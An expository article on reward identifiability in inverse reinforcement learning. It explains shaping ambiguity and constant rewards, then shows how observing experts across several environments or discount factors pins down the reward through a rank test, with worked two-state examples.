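# Identifying rewards from behavior across several environments, discount factors and experts

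## Why one policy in one environment leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from the way it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises when we can observe the behavior but can't write down the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labor economist who wants to recover workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, and an engineer who watches expert drivers and wants a reward that would make a machine drive the same way.

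Both directions use the same model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of finitely many states, and the agent picks one of finitely many actions. The transition probability $T(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$, and it depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as $\gamma^3$. The environment consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward, which is unknown. The expert is the agent whose behavior an observer watches to infer its reward. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the expert takes each action in each state, and the value function gives the total discounted reward the expert expects from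 each state onward.

A world with two states is enough to show most of what follows. The reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 2, whatever the agent does. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.5. In state 1 the best plan is to stay forever, so the state's optimal value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. In state 2 the best plan is to switch to state 1 and stay there, so the optimal value is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

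An optimal expert is an agent that, in every state, takes an action leading to the highest total reward. Here it always stays in state 1 and always leaves state 2. An observer learns very little about the reward from this behavior. The expert would have done the same if the reward in state 1 had been 1,000 or 0.001. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every action is then equally good. So does a reward that gives a fixed positive amount for the expert's action in each state and zero for any other action. The amount must be the same in every state, because otherwise a larger reward in another state could give the expert a reason to act differently.

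Control theorists studied this difficulty before machine learning researchers did. In 1964, Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing the control policies that minimize it. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Sargent (1978), for example, tried to infer the right wage from how firms' demand for labor changed over time. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, addressed the ambiguity directly, giving necessary and sufficient conditions for two different criteria to produce the same optimal control law when the dynamics stay fixed. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, then observed that constructing a reward from states and actions is an ill-posed problem.

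Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave one of the first full treatments of the problem in machine learning. It characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". As a heuristic remedy, it proposed using linear programming to find the reward in the set that separates the observed policy most widely from other policies. This method returns a single reward and rules out the zero reward, but it gives no reason to think that the expert has that reward rather than another in the set.

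### Experts who sometimes take the worse action

An optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much. Much of the theory therefore uses a soft-optimal expert, which maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by a temperature $\lambda$. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero when the expert always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the expert takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often.

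To write the resulting policy down, let $V(s)$ be the value function, now with the entropy bonuses included, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the total the expert expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on as usual afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The soft-optimal expert then chooses with probabilities

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

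The second equation merely ensures that the probabilities in each state add up to one.

In the two-state world with $\lambda = 1$, this expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.62 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.38. The two states offer the same onward choices and differ only in reward, so their values differ by exactly 1. Moving to state 1 rather than state 2 therefore adds 0.5 after discounting, and the odds of choosing state 1 are $e^{0.5}$ to 1, or about 1.65 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same reward would have the expert stay in state 1 more than 99 percent of the time, and as the temperature falls toward zero, the soft-optimal expert approaches the optimal one.

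The frequencies now give information about the reward that the optimal expert's behavior did not. If the reward in state 1 were 2 instead of 1, the expert would stay there with probability 0.73, and an observer who knows the temperature could tell the difference. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can't determine the scale of the reward, because multiplying both the reward and the temperature by ten leaves the behavior unchanged.

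The model also has a motivation that doesn't rely on entropy, though whether real people or animals choose this way is a separate question. Economists who study sequences of choices assume that a person always takes the best available option, counting a small random payoff on each option that the person sees and the researcher does not. If those hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. Kang proves the equivalence and notes that records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, because both produce the same behavior.

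### The reward formula

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterizes exactly how much a soft-optimal policy reveals about the reward in a single environment. It assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, and has watched the expert long enough to know the probability of each action in each state exactly. More data of the same kind therefore cannot resolve any remaining ambiguity about the reward.

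Take the logarithm of the policy and multiply by $\lambda$. The left side becomes $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ and the right side becomes $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and moving the reward to one side gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with $v$ equal to the expert's value function $V$. So an observer who knew the policy and the value function could read off the reward. The observer knows the policy. The value function is a sum of future rewards, and those are exactly what nobody has seen.

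The observed policy is compatible with every function $v$ of the state. By Theorem 1 of the paper, we can choose any number for $v$ in each state and compute a reward from the formula, and an expert with that reward has $v$ as its value function and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy.

The proof takes two steps. First, insert the constructed reward into the equation for $V$. The terms in the future value of $v$ cancel, and what remains is $v(s)$ plus $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the summed probabilities, which is $v(s)$ plus zero. So $v$ satisfies the equation that a value function has to satisfy. The second step is to show that nothing else does. Suppose the true value function of the constructed reward were some other $V$, and let $g$ be the difference $V - v$ divided by $\lambda$. The same substitution yields

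$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, g(s')\Big).$$

At the state where $g$ is smallest, the right side is an average of terms no smaller than $e^{\gamma g_{\min}}$, so $g_{\min} \geq \gamma\, g_{\min}$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $g_{\min} \geq 0$. The same argument at the state where $g$ is largest gives $g_{\max} \leq 0$. Hence $g$ is zero everywhere and the two value functions are the same.

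A different way to see it is to follow the money. Take two rewards built from two choices of $v$, and let $\Phi$ be the difference between those choices. The rewards differ by $\Phi(s)$ minus the discounted expected $\Phi$ of the next state. Along any path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the extra payments add up, on average, to

$$\Phi(s_0) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \cdots = \Phi(s_0).$$

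Everything after the first term cancels. What remains depends only on where the expert starts, so the expert has no reason to act differently. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adjustments of this form, which they called shaping, leave optimal policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues add the converse for a soft-optimal expert in one fixed environment, where only rewards related by shaping produce the observed policy. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the parallel result in economics, from 2002.

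With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $n \times k$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, because the probabilities sum to one, so it supplies $n \times (k-1)$ in all. That leaves $n$ numbers that the observer can choose freely, which are the $n$ values of $v$. For example, a problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards, 300 observed probabilities and 100 free numbers. Giving the expert more actions does not reduce the number of free numbers, because each new action adds $n$ unknown rewards and $n$ observations. Only $n-1$ of the free numbers matter, because raising $v` by the same amount in every state raises every reward by a common amount, which does not affect behavior in this setting.

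### A rival reward in the two-state world

The two-state world has four reward numbers and two observed probabilities, so two numbers are free, one value $v$ for each state. The true reward corresponds to the true values, which are about 2.95 for state 1 and 1.95 for state 2, including entropy bonuses. The simplest alternative sets $v$ to zero in both states, which reduces the formula to $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$, so the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. Setting $v$ to 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2 gives a third, stranger reward.

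| | Observed probability | True reward | Rival reward, $\log \pi$ | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0.62 | 1 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| State 1, switch | 0.38 | 1 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| State 2, stay | 0.38 | 0 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| State 2, switch | 0.62 | 0 | −0.47 | 1.53 |

All three rewards produce exactly the observed probabilities at $\gamma = 0.5$. This is easy to check by hand for the rival reward, $\log \pi$. Both states have value zero under this reward, so the future adds nothing to either action, and the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\log \pi) = \pi$.

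The third reward gives a higher reward for every action in state 2 than for any action in state 1, yet an expert who pursues it still spends most of its time in state 1. Leaving state 2 earns 1.53, but to earn that again the expert must return from state 1. Returning carries a penalty of 1.97, compared with 0.47 for staying in state 1, and the discounted value of being in state 2 is 1, which is less than the difference of 1.5. The expert prefers state 1 under the first reward and state 2 under the third, but both rewards are consistent with its behavior.

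An observer who only wants to copy the expert in the same environment can use any of the three rewards, or the policy alone. But the three rewards can give different forecasts of what the expert would do if something changed. Suppose the same expert, with the same reward, stopped caring about the future, so that $\gamma$ fell to 0. The expert's reward in state 1 is 1 for both staying and switching, so the expert would be indifferent and would stay with probability 0.5. Forecasting from the rival reward gives 0.62, the same probability as before $\gamma$ changed, because the rival puts the whole preference into the immediate reward. Forecasting from the third reward gives 0.82.

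Changing the transitions also distinguishes the rival from the true reward. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" now moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. In state 1, an expert with the true reward would then choose "stay" only 38 percent of the time. An expert with the rival reward would still choose "stay" 62 percent of the time, even though it now takes the agent out of the state that the true reward favors. The values under the rival are zero in any environment with these states and actions, so an expert who pursued it would use the same policy in all of them.

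Cao and colleagues connect this point to the Lucas critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in people's past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do under a new economic policy, because those decisions were responses to the old one. The reward stays the same when the policy changes, so an observer who wants to predict people's new decisions needs the actual reward, not just one that fits their past decisions.

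A well-known family of algorithms arrives at the rival reward. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one program imitates the expert while a classifier is trained to distinguish the imitation from the original, and the classifier's internal score serves as the learned reward. Kang finds that with a perfect imitation and an optimal classifier, this score converges to $\log \pi(a|s)$. The method then tries to split the score into reward and future value, but Kang finds that the split is unique only under several strict conditions, one of which is that the reward depends on the state alone. That condition would rule out the rival in the two-state world, because "stay" and "switch" would then have the same reward in a given state. But an observer would have to assume the condition, as nothing in the expert's behavior supports it.

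Cao and colleagues see a similar shortcut in many maximum-entropy methods, which assign each whole sequence of states and actions a probability that grows exponentially with its summed reward. They read these methods as tacitly assuming that the value function is constant, meaning that the expert is myopic. By the theorem, any $v$ fits the data, including a constant one. The assumption is therefore legitimate in a narrow sense, but fitting the data also cannot show that it is wrong.

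### Separating the present from the future

Go back to the logarithm of the policy, before the rearrangement:

$$\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s).$$

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice among them. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward, the value of the states it leads to, or both, and the policy reflects only their sum. If the expert stays in state 1 more often than not, the reward for staying may be high or state 1 may be valuable as the next state, and one policy in one environment is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

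However, of the two terms in the sum, only the future one depends on $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities. If an observer can also watch an expert with the same reward under a different discount factor, or in a world where the same actions lead to different states, that term changes and the present reward does not. In the two-state world, watching the expert at both $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ settles the reward up to a constant. The policy at $\gamma = 0$ shows that staying and switching give the same reward in each state, so the preference for state 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ must come entirely from the future term.

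## What it means to identify a reward

Giving an expert five extra points at every step, whatever it does, doesn't change how it ranks its plans. Watching the two-state expert at two discount factors therefore determines its reward only up to a constant. A definition of success shouldn't require an observer to detect differences that never affect behavior, so it has to specify which differences those are.

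Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. In their paper the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list with one number per state. Multiplying the list by a positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, gives an equivalent reward, and no other change does. To check whether two rewards are equivalent, an observer can rescale each one so that its worst state has reward 0 and its best state has reward 1, then see whether the results match. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) are equivalent because both become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

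To prove that no other rewards are equivalent, Amin and Singh build an environment that separates any two rewards whose rescaled lists differ. If the lists differ on which state is best or worst, a direct choice between two states is enough. Otherwise they differ on the reward of some state in between. Suppose that state has reward 0.3 on one list and 0.5 on the other. At every step, the expert chooses between going to that state for certain and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.4 and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.4, so an expert with the first reward always gambles and an expert with the second never does.

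Amin and Singh use this definition to separate two reasons why an observer can fail to find the reward. Representational unidentifiability is the inability to choose among behaviorally equivalent rewards. No observation removes it, and they regard it as superficial. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards are not equivalent but the observed environment does not distinguish them, and a better choice of environments can remove it. For an optimal expert in the two-state world, a reward of 1,000 in state 1 instead of 1 is a representational difference. The rival reward $\log \pi$ is an experimental one, because it leads to different behavior from the true reward when the effects of the two actions are swapped.

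### How a second environment shrinks the feasible set

The feasible set contains all rewards consistent with the behavior observed so far. For an optimal expert, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes it with linear inequalities. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state when the expert follows its policy, and let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent who takes action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal for $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

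$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the vector of state values under the expert's policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi - P_a$ gives the average value of the next state under the expert's action minus the average under $a$. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy raises the average value of the next state. In the two-state world, where the expert always heads for state 1, all the inequalities reduce to $R(1) \geq R(2)$.

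When the observer sees the same expert in a second environment, the reward must also satisfy a second list of inequalities. The new feasible set is the intersection of the two sets, so it is no larger than either one.

In an example with three states, A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0 and 0.3. When the expert can move from any state to any other, it goes to A and stays there, so A's reward is at least as high as the other two. When it can move only between B and C, it settles in C, so C's reward is at least as high as B's. Unless all three rewards are equal, they can be rescaled so that A has 1, B has 0 and C has some number between 0 and 1. In a third environment, the expert chooses at every step between going to C and a coin flip between A and B. It takes the coin flip, so C's rescaled reward is at most 0.5. Amin and Singh build a search algorithm from repeated gambles of this sort.

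These inequalities assume that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state. If the observer has only a recorded path, Amin and Singh count a reward as feasible when at least one optimal policy for it agrees with the recorded actions. The set of feasible rewards is then larger, because the path doesn't show what the expert would do in states it never visits.

They illustrate the effect of new environments with a maze. Each square is a state, and the agent can stay put or move in one of four directions unless a wall blocks it. In the first layout, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts, and then stays there. The simplest explanation is that only x is rewarding, but the agent could behave the same way if another square, y, had a smaller reward and the agent passed through y whenever a shortest path to x allowed it. Because the agent leaves y to reach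 x, its behavior limits how large y's reward can be relative to x's, but y's reward could also be zero.

With the walls in a second arrangement, the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding too. A third arrangement shows how the agent trades y off against x. It goes to y when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer. If we assume that the agent stays at the square it reaches and that no other square has a reward, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y's reward is at least $\gamma^7$ times x's. At a discount factor of 0.8, which Amin and Singh use in their simulations, that is about 21 percent of x's reward. Any square from which the agent walks to x gives an upper bound on y's reward in the same way.

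### The constant reward

A reward that is the same in every state satisfies all of the inequalities with equality in every environment, so it belongs to every feasible set and to every intersection of feasible sets.

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward is not behaviorally equivalent to any other kind, and the difference is more than a choice of units. An observer still can't rule it out, because the observer sees only one optimal policy and not the whole set. Amin and Singh count this ambiguity as representational and write an exception for it into their definition of success. An algorithm identifies the reward if its output is behaviorally equivalent to the true reward, except that it may return anything when the true reward is constant. They need some such exception because an indifferent expert may act exactly like one with a non-constant reward, and an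 algorithm that always recognized the indifferent expert would get the other one wrong.

Whether a constant reward can explain the expert's behavior depends on how the expert breaks ties. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an optimal expert who takes every optimal action some of the time. If that expert never leaves state 1, leaving must be strictly worse than staying, which rules out a constant reward.

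A constant reward is easier to rule out when the expert is soft-optimal. Under a constant reward, all actions have the same value, so a soft-optimal expert chooses among them uniformly at random. If the expert takes one action more often than another in even one state, the reward is not constant.

An expert that acts uniformly at random need not have a constant reward. In the two-state world with $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose the reward in state 1 is 1 for staying and 2 for leaving, and the reward in state 2 is 0 for staying and −1 for leaving. The value of state 1 is then 2 higher than that of state 2, or 1 higher after discounting, which offsets the difference in immediate reward between the two actions in each state. The expert therefore acts uniformly at random. At $\gamma = 0$ it would favor leaving state 1 and staying in state 2, so observing it at a second discount factor would distinguish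 this reward from a constant one.

### What stays open under each assumption

An optimal expert's behavior doesn't determine the scale of its reward, because nothing in the behavior has known units. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) supplies the units by adding a known task reward to the unknown one and having the expert maximize the sum. In the paper's example, the unknown part is a driver's lasting sense of good driving, and the known part could be a reward for parallel parking.

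Suppose the parking maneuver earns a known reward of 1.5 but would box in a neighboring car. A driver whose unknown reward for boxing in the car is −1 parks anyway, while one whose unknown reward is −2 drives on, so doubling the unknown reward now changes behavior. Amin and colleagues prove that two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. By convention, they set the reward of one reference state to zero to remove the constant. The known reward also helps rule out an indifferent expert, because a driver who gives up 1.5 points must care about something else.

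For a soft-optimal expert, the temperature $\lambda$ can also fix the scale of the reward. If the expert chooses one action over another at odds of $e$ to 1, the two actions differ in total value by exactly $\lambda$. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can therefore calculate differences in value in the units of the reward. Without $\lambda$, the scale remains unknown, however many environments the observer sees. Recent work still tends to assume that the temperature is known, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. That is reasonable when the expert is a program whose designers chose the temperature, but a human expert has no such setting to look up.

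| Expert | Open after one environment | Open after every environment | Can behavior exclude a constant reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Every reward that satisfies the inequalities | Scale and shift | No, unless the expert is known to use all its optimal actions |
| Optimal, with a known task reward added | Every reward that satisfies the inequalities for the sum | Shift | Yes, if the expert gives up task reward |
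| Soft-optimal, known temperature | One free number per state | Shift | Yes, if the expert does not act uniformly |
| Soft-optimal, unknown temperature | One free number per state, and the scale | Scale and shift | Yes, if the expert does not act uniformly |

The shift appears in every row because the process never ends, so the expert collects the constant at every step whatever it does. Skalse and colleagues also allow terminal states, which end the process and have zero reward by definition. If the expert can reach one, adding a constant to all the other rewards can change its behavior. A positive constant gives it an incentive to delay termination, and a negative one gives it an incentive to terminate sooner.

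The table also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and the action. If it can depend on the next state as well, one environment leaves a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal odds. The reward could be 1 in both states, or 0 in one and 2 in the other. The average is 1 either way, so the expert acts the same. But if the odds change so that the state with reward 2 comes up one time in ten, the averages are 1 and 0.2.

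Skalse and colleagues show that a soft-optimal policy of known temperature in one environment determines the reward up to this freedom and shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses noisily now but values actions as if it would act optimally from the next step on. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward can fit the old environment perfectly and still imply any average reward in a new environment for every action whose transition probabilities change. Assuming that the expert's reward does not depend on the next state solves this problem, but the observer may have no evidence for that assumption.

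### Copying and forecasting ask for less

Some observers don't need to know the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues' general test is that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question.

The ambiguity in the table is harmless for copying a soft-optimal expert of known temperature in the same environment, because every reward that fits leads back to the observed policy. It matters for an optimal expert, because a constant reward also fits the expert's behavior, and an agent pursuing a constant reward could act in any way at all. An observer who wants a reward that reproduces an optimal expert's policy therefore can't take just any member of the feasible set. In *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aim to copy an expert rather than identify its reward. In their highway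 driving example, replaying the expert's recorded moves would fail because the traffic is different each time. They instead learn a reward built from known features of the situation, without guaranteeing that it is the expert's true reward, and use it to produce a policy meant to perform about as well as the expert's.

Forecasting behavior in one particular new environment requires more than copying the expert but less than identifying its reward. In the example with states A, B and C, suppose the observer has seen only the first environment, where the expert could go anywhere and went to A. If some of the moves between B and C then disappear, but the expert can still reach A in one step from anywhere and stay there, it will go to A at any discount factor unless it values another state exactly as much. The observer can forecast this without knowing how B compares with C. If A disappears instead,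 the feasible rewards lead to different forecasts.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this goal precise for soft-optimal experts. They say that two observed environments generalize to a third if every reward compatible with the first two produces an optimal policy in the third, and they prove an exact condition for this. They mention a Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions, as an example. The Lucas critique applies, so an economist has to learn something about investors' preferences. But under this definition, the economist does not need to identify any feature of those preferences that would not change trading under the tax.

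## Observing two environments and the rank test

A single soft-optimal policy leaves one free number per state, because the observer doesn't know the expert's value function. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment brings another unknown value function, but also a second formula for the same reward. Let $\pi^1$, $T^1$, $\gamma_1$ and $v^1$ be the policy, transition probabilities, discount factor and value function in environment 1, and use the superscript or subscript 2 for environment 2. Then

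$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi^1(a|s) + v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s'|s,a)\,v^1(s') = \lambda \log \pi^2(a|s) + v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s'|s,a)\,v^2(s').$$

Dropping the reward and collecting the values on one side gives

$$\Big[v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s'|s,a)\,v^1(s')\Big] - \Big[v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s'|s,a)\,v^2(s')\Big] = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^2(a|s)}{\pi^1(a|s)}.$$

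The values are the only unknowns in this equation, and it is linear in them. There is one equation for each state and action, so $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions give $|A||S|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. An observer who can solve them for $v^1$ can substitute it into the reward formula to get the reward.

The solution is never unique, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $v^1$ by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $v^2$ by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ and changes neither policy. At best, the reward is identified up to an additive constant.

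### From a condition to a test

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s'|s,a)\,w^1(s') = w^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s'|s,a)\,w^2(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

forces at least one of the functions $w^1$ and $w^2$ to be constant, meaning that it has the same value in every state. Their Theorem 2 covers two soft-optimal experts who face the same reward in such a pair. A reward that fits both policies either does not exist or is identified up to a constant. The proof uses a basic fact about linear systems, that any two solutions differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the right. That zero system is the equation above, so two candidates for the value functions can differ only by constants, and so can the rewards computed from them.

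The condition covers infinitely many pairs of functions, which makes it awkward to check directly. Rolland and colleagues replace it with a single number. For each action $a$, let $T^i_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks for all actions:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

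The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns such that none is a combination of the others. Theorem 3 of the paper states that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if $M$ has rank $2|S|-1$. (In the linear system the right-hand blocks carry a minus sign, but changing the sign of a column does not change the rank.)

To see that the rank test and the value-distinguishing condition agree, suppose first that the rank is $2|S|-1$. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, so the solutions of the homogeneous system form a line. The constants $w^1 = c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $w^2 = c/(1-\gamma_2)$ form a line of solutions as $c$ varies, so there are no others, and the pair is value-distinguishing.

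Conversely, suppose the pair is value-distinguishing. In any solution, one of the two functions is constant, say $w^1 = c$. The left side of the equation is then $(1-\gamma_1)c$ for every state and action, so $(I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)\,w^2 = (1-\gamma_1)c\,\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector. Because $\gamma_2 < 1$, the matrix $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ is invertible, and $w^2$ must be the constant $(1-\gamma_1)c/(1-\gamma_2)$. Every solution therefore lies on the same line, and the rank is $2|S|-1$.

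Cao and colleagues proved that the condition is sufficient, and the rank test shows that it is also necessary. If the rank is lower, the zero system has a solution $(w^1, w^2)$ off the line. Adding $w^1$ to $v^1$ and $w^2$ to $v^2$ changes both formulas for the reward by the same amount, so the new reward still fits both policies. The change cannot be a constant, because the inverse matrices would then put $w^1$ and $w^2$ on the line.

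To fix the constant as well, the observer needs outside information. Cao and colleagues mention observing the reward or the value directly in at least one state. A survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists another condition, that the observer already knows some policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state. Averaging the reward formula over that policy's actions removes the reward and leaves as many equations as unknown values. These equations have exactly one solution, so under this condition a single environment is enough to determine the reward completely.

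### The two-state world by hand

Take the two-state world again, with a reward of 1 in state 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 in both environments. "Stay" always works. "Switch" always succeeds in environment 1 and succeeds half the time in environment 2. The stacked matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.55 & -0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix},$$

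with the two rows for "stay" on top and the two for "switch" below. In the zero system, the "stay" rows read $0.1\,w^1(s) = 0.1\,w^2(s)$, so the two functions are equal and we can call both $w$. The row for switching out of state 1 then reads $w(1) - 0.9\,w(2) = 0.55\,w(1) - 0.45\,w(2)$, which gives $w(1) = w(2)$. The last row gives the same result. Only constants survive, so the rank is 4 − 1 = 3, as the test requires.

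At a temperature of 1, the expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.71 in environment 1 and 0.69 in environment 2. In state 2 it switches with those same probabilities. Solving the four equations shows that in environment 1 the value of state 1 is exactly 1 higher than that of state 2. The logarithm of the odds 0.71 to 0.29 is 0.9. By the reward formula, staying in state 1 then earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 more than staying in state 2. It earns the same as leaving state 1, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. This is the true reward up to a constant. Under the rival reward $\log \pi$, built from the policy in environment 1, the expert would stay in state 1 with probability 0.71 in both environments, so the 0.69 in environment 2 rules it out.

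If the two environments are identical, the zero system becomes $(I - \gamma T_a)(w^1 - w^2) = 0$, which holds whenever $w^1 = w^2$. The solutions then have $|S|$ free parameters and the rank is only $|S|$, which is 2 here, so the second environment adds no information.

### More than two experts

Each further expert adds $|S|$ unknown values and $|A||S|$ equations that set its formula for the reward equal to expert 1's. Rolland and colleagues prove that three experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the enlarged matrix has rank $3|S|-1$, and the same construction for $n$ experts requires rank $n|S|-1$.

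Three experts can satisfy the rank test even when no two of them do. Consider a new world with states A, B and C, and one discount factor throughout. "Stay" always keeps the expert in its current state, and "go" always leads from B and C to A. From A, "go" leads to B in environment 1 and to C in environment 2, but leaves the expert at A in environment 3. As before, the "stay" rows make the functions $w$ equal across environments. Comparing environments 1 and 2 gives $w(\text{B}) = w(\text{C})$ and leaves $w(\text{A})$ free, so the rank is 4 instead of the required 5. Environments 1 and 3 leave $w(\text{C})$ free, and environments 2 and 3 leave $w(\text{B})$ free. All three together make $w$ constant, and the enlarged matrix has the required rank of 8.

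### How often environments pass

In 2022, Rolland and colleagues ran the test on environments with 18 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transitions. Identification requires rank 35, and the matrix had rank 35 in all 100 runs. They used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so these experiments illustrate the theorem but do not show how well the test works when those inputs are estimated from data.

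*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on experts who must also respect constraints, shows that an arbitrarily small change to any two environments is enough to pass the rank test, provided that the class of environments under study contains at least one passing pair. The argument starts from any two transition laws, even identical ones, and mixes in a fraction $\tau$ of a passing pair. At $\tau = 1$, some $(2|S|-1) \times (2|S|-1)$ block of the matrix has a nonzero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in $\tau$ and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero for only finitely many values of $\tau$. The test is therefore passed for all sufficiently small $\tau > 0$.

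Rolland and colleagues also tried a 10-by-10 gridworld, where the agent moves up, down, left or right and stays put if a wall blocks it. With probability $\alpha$, the agent lands on a random neighboring square instead of the intended one. The true reward is a number for each square, minus a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and 0 for up. With $\alpha = 0.4$ in one environment, $\alpha = 0.2$ in the other and a discount factor of 0.9 in both, the rank test succeeds and the recovered reward matches the true one up to a constant.

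A short calculation shows why a change in noise is enough. In any square, the random part of the move is the same for all four actions, so it cancels when we subtract the zero-system equation for one action from that for another. The resulting equations require $0.6\,w^1 - 0.8\,w^2$ to be equal in all the squares to which the four intended moves lead. Because blocked moves leave the agent in place, this combination has the same value in a corner square and both of its neighbors. Applying the condition square by square extends the equality along the edges and across the board. The combination is therefore constant, and putting that back into the equations makes $w^1$ and $w^2$ constant too.

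The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has two errors. It inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the rank is $2|S|-1$, and it reverses the signs of the value terms in the reward formula. Setting one of the unknown values to zero before solving fixes the first error, and using the formula at the top of this section fixes the second.

The rank test is pass or fail, so a pair of environments can pass even when the expert behaves almost identically in both. In the two-state world, the rank is 3 whenever "switch" can fail in environment 2. But if "switch" succeeds 99 percent of the time there, the expert's probability of staying in state 1 differs between the environments by only about 0.0002, a difference an observer would need millions of decisions to detect.

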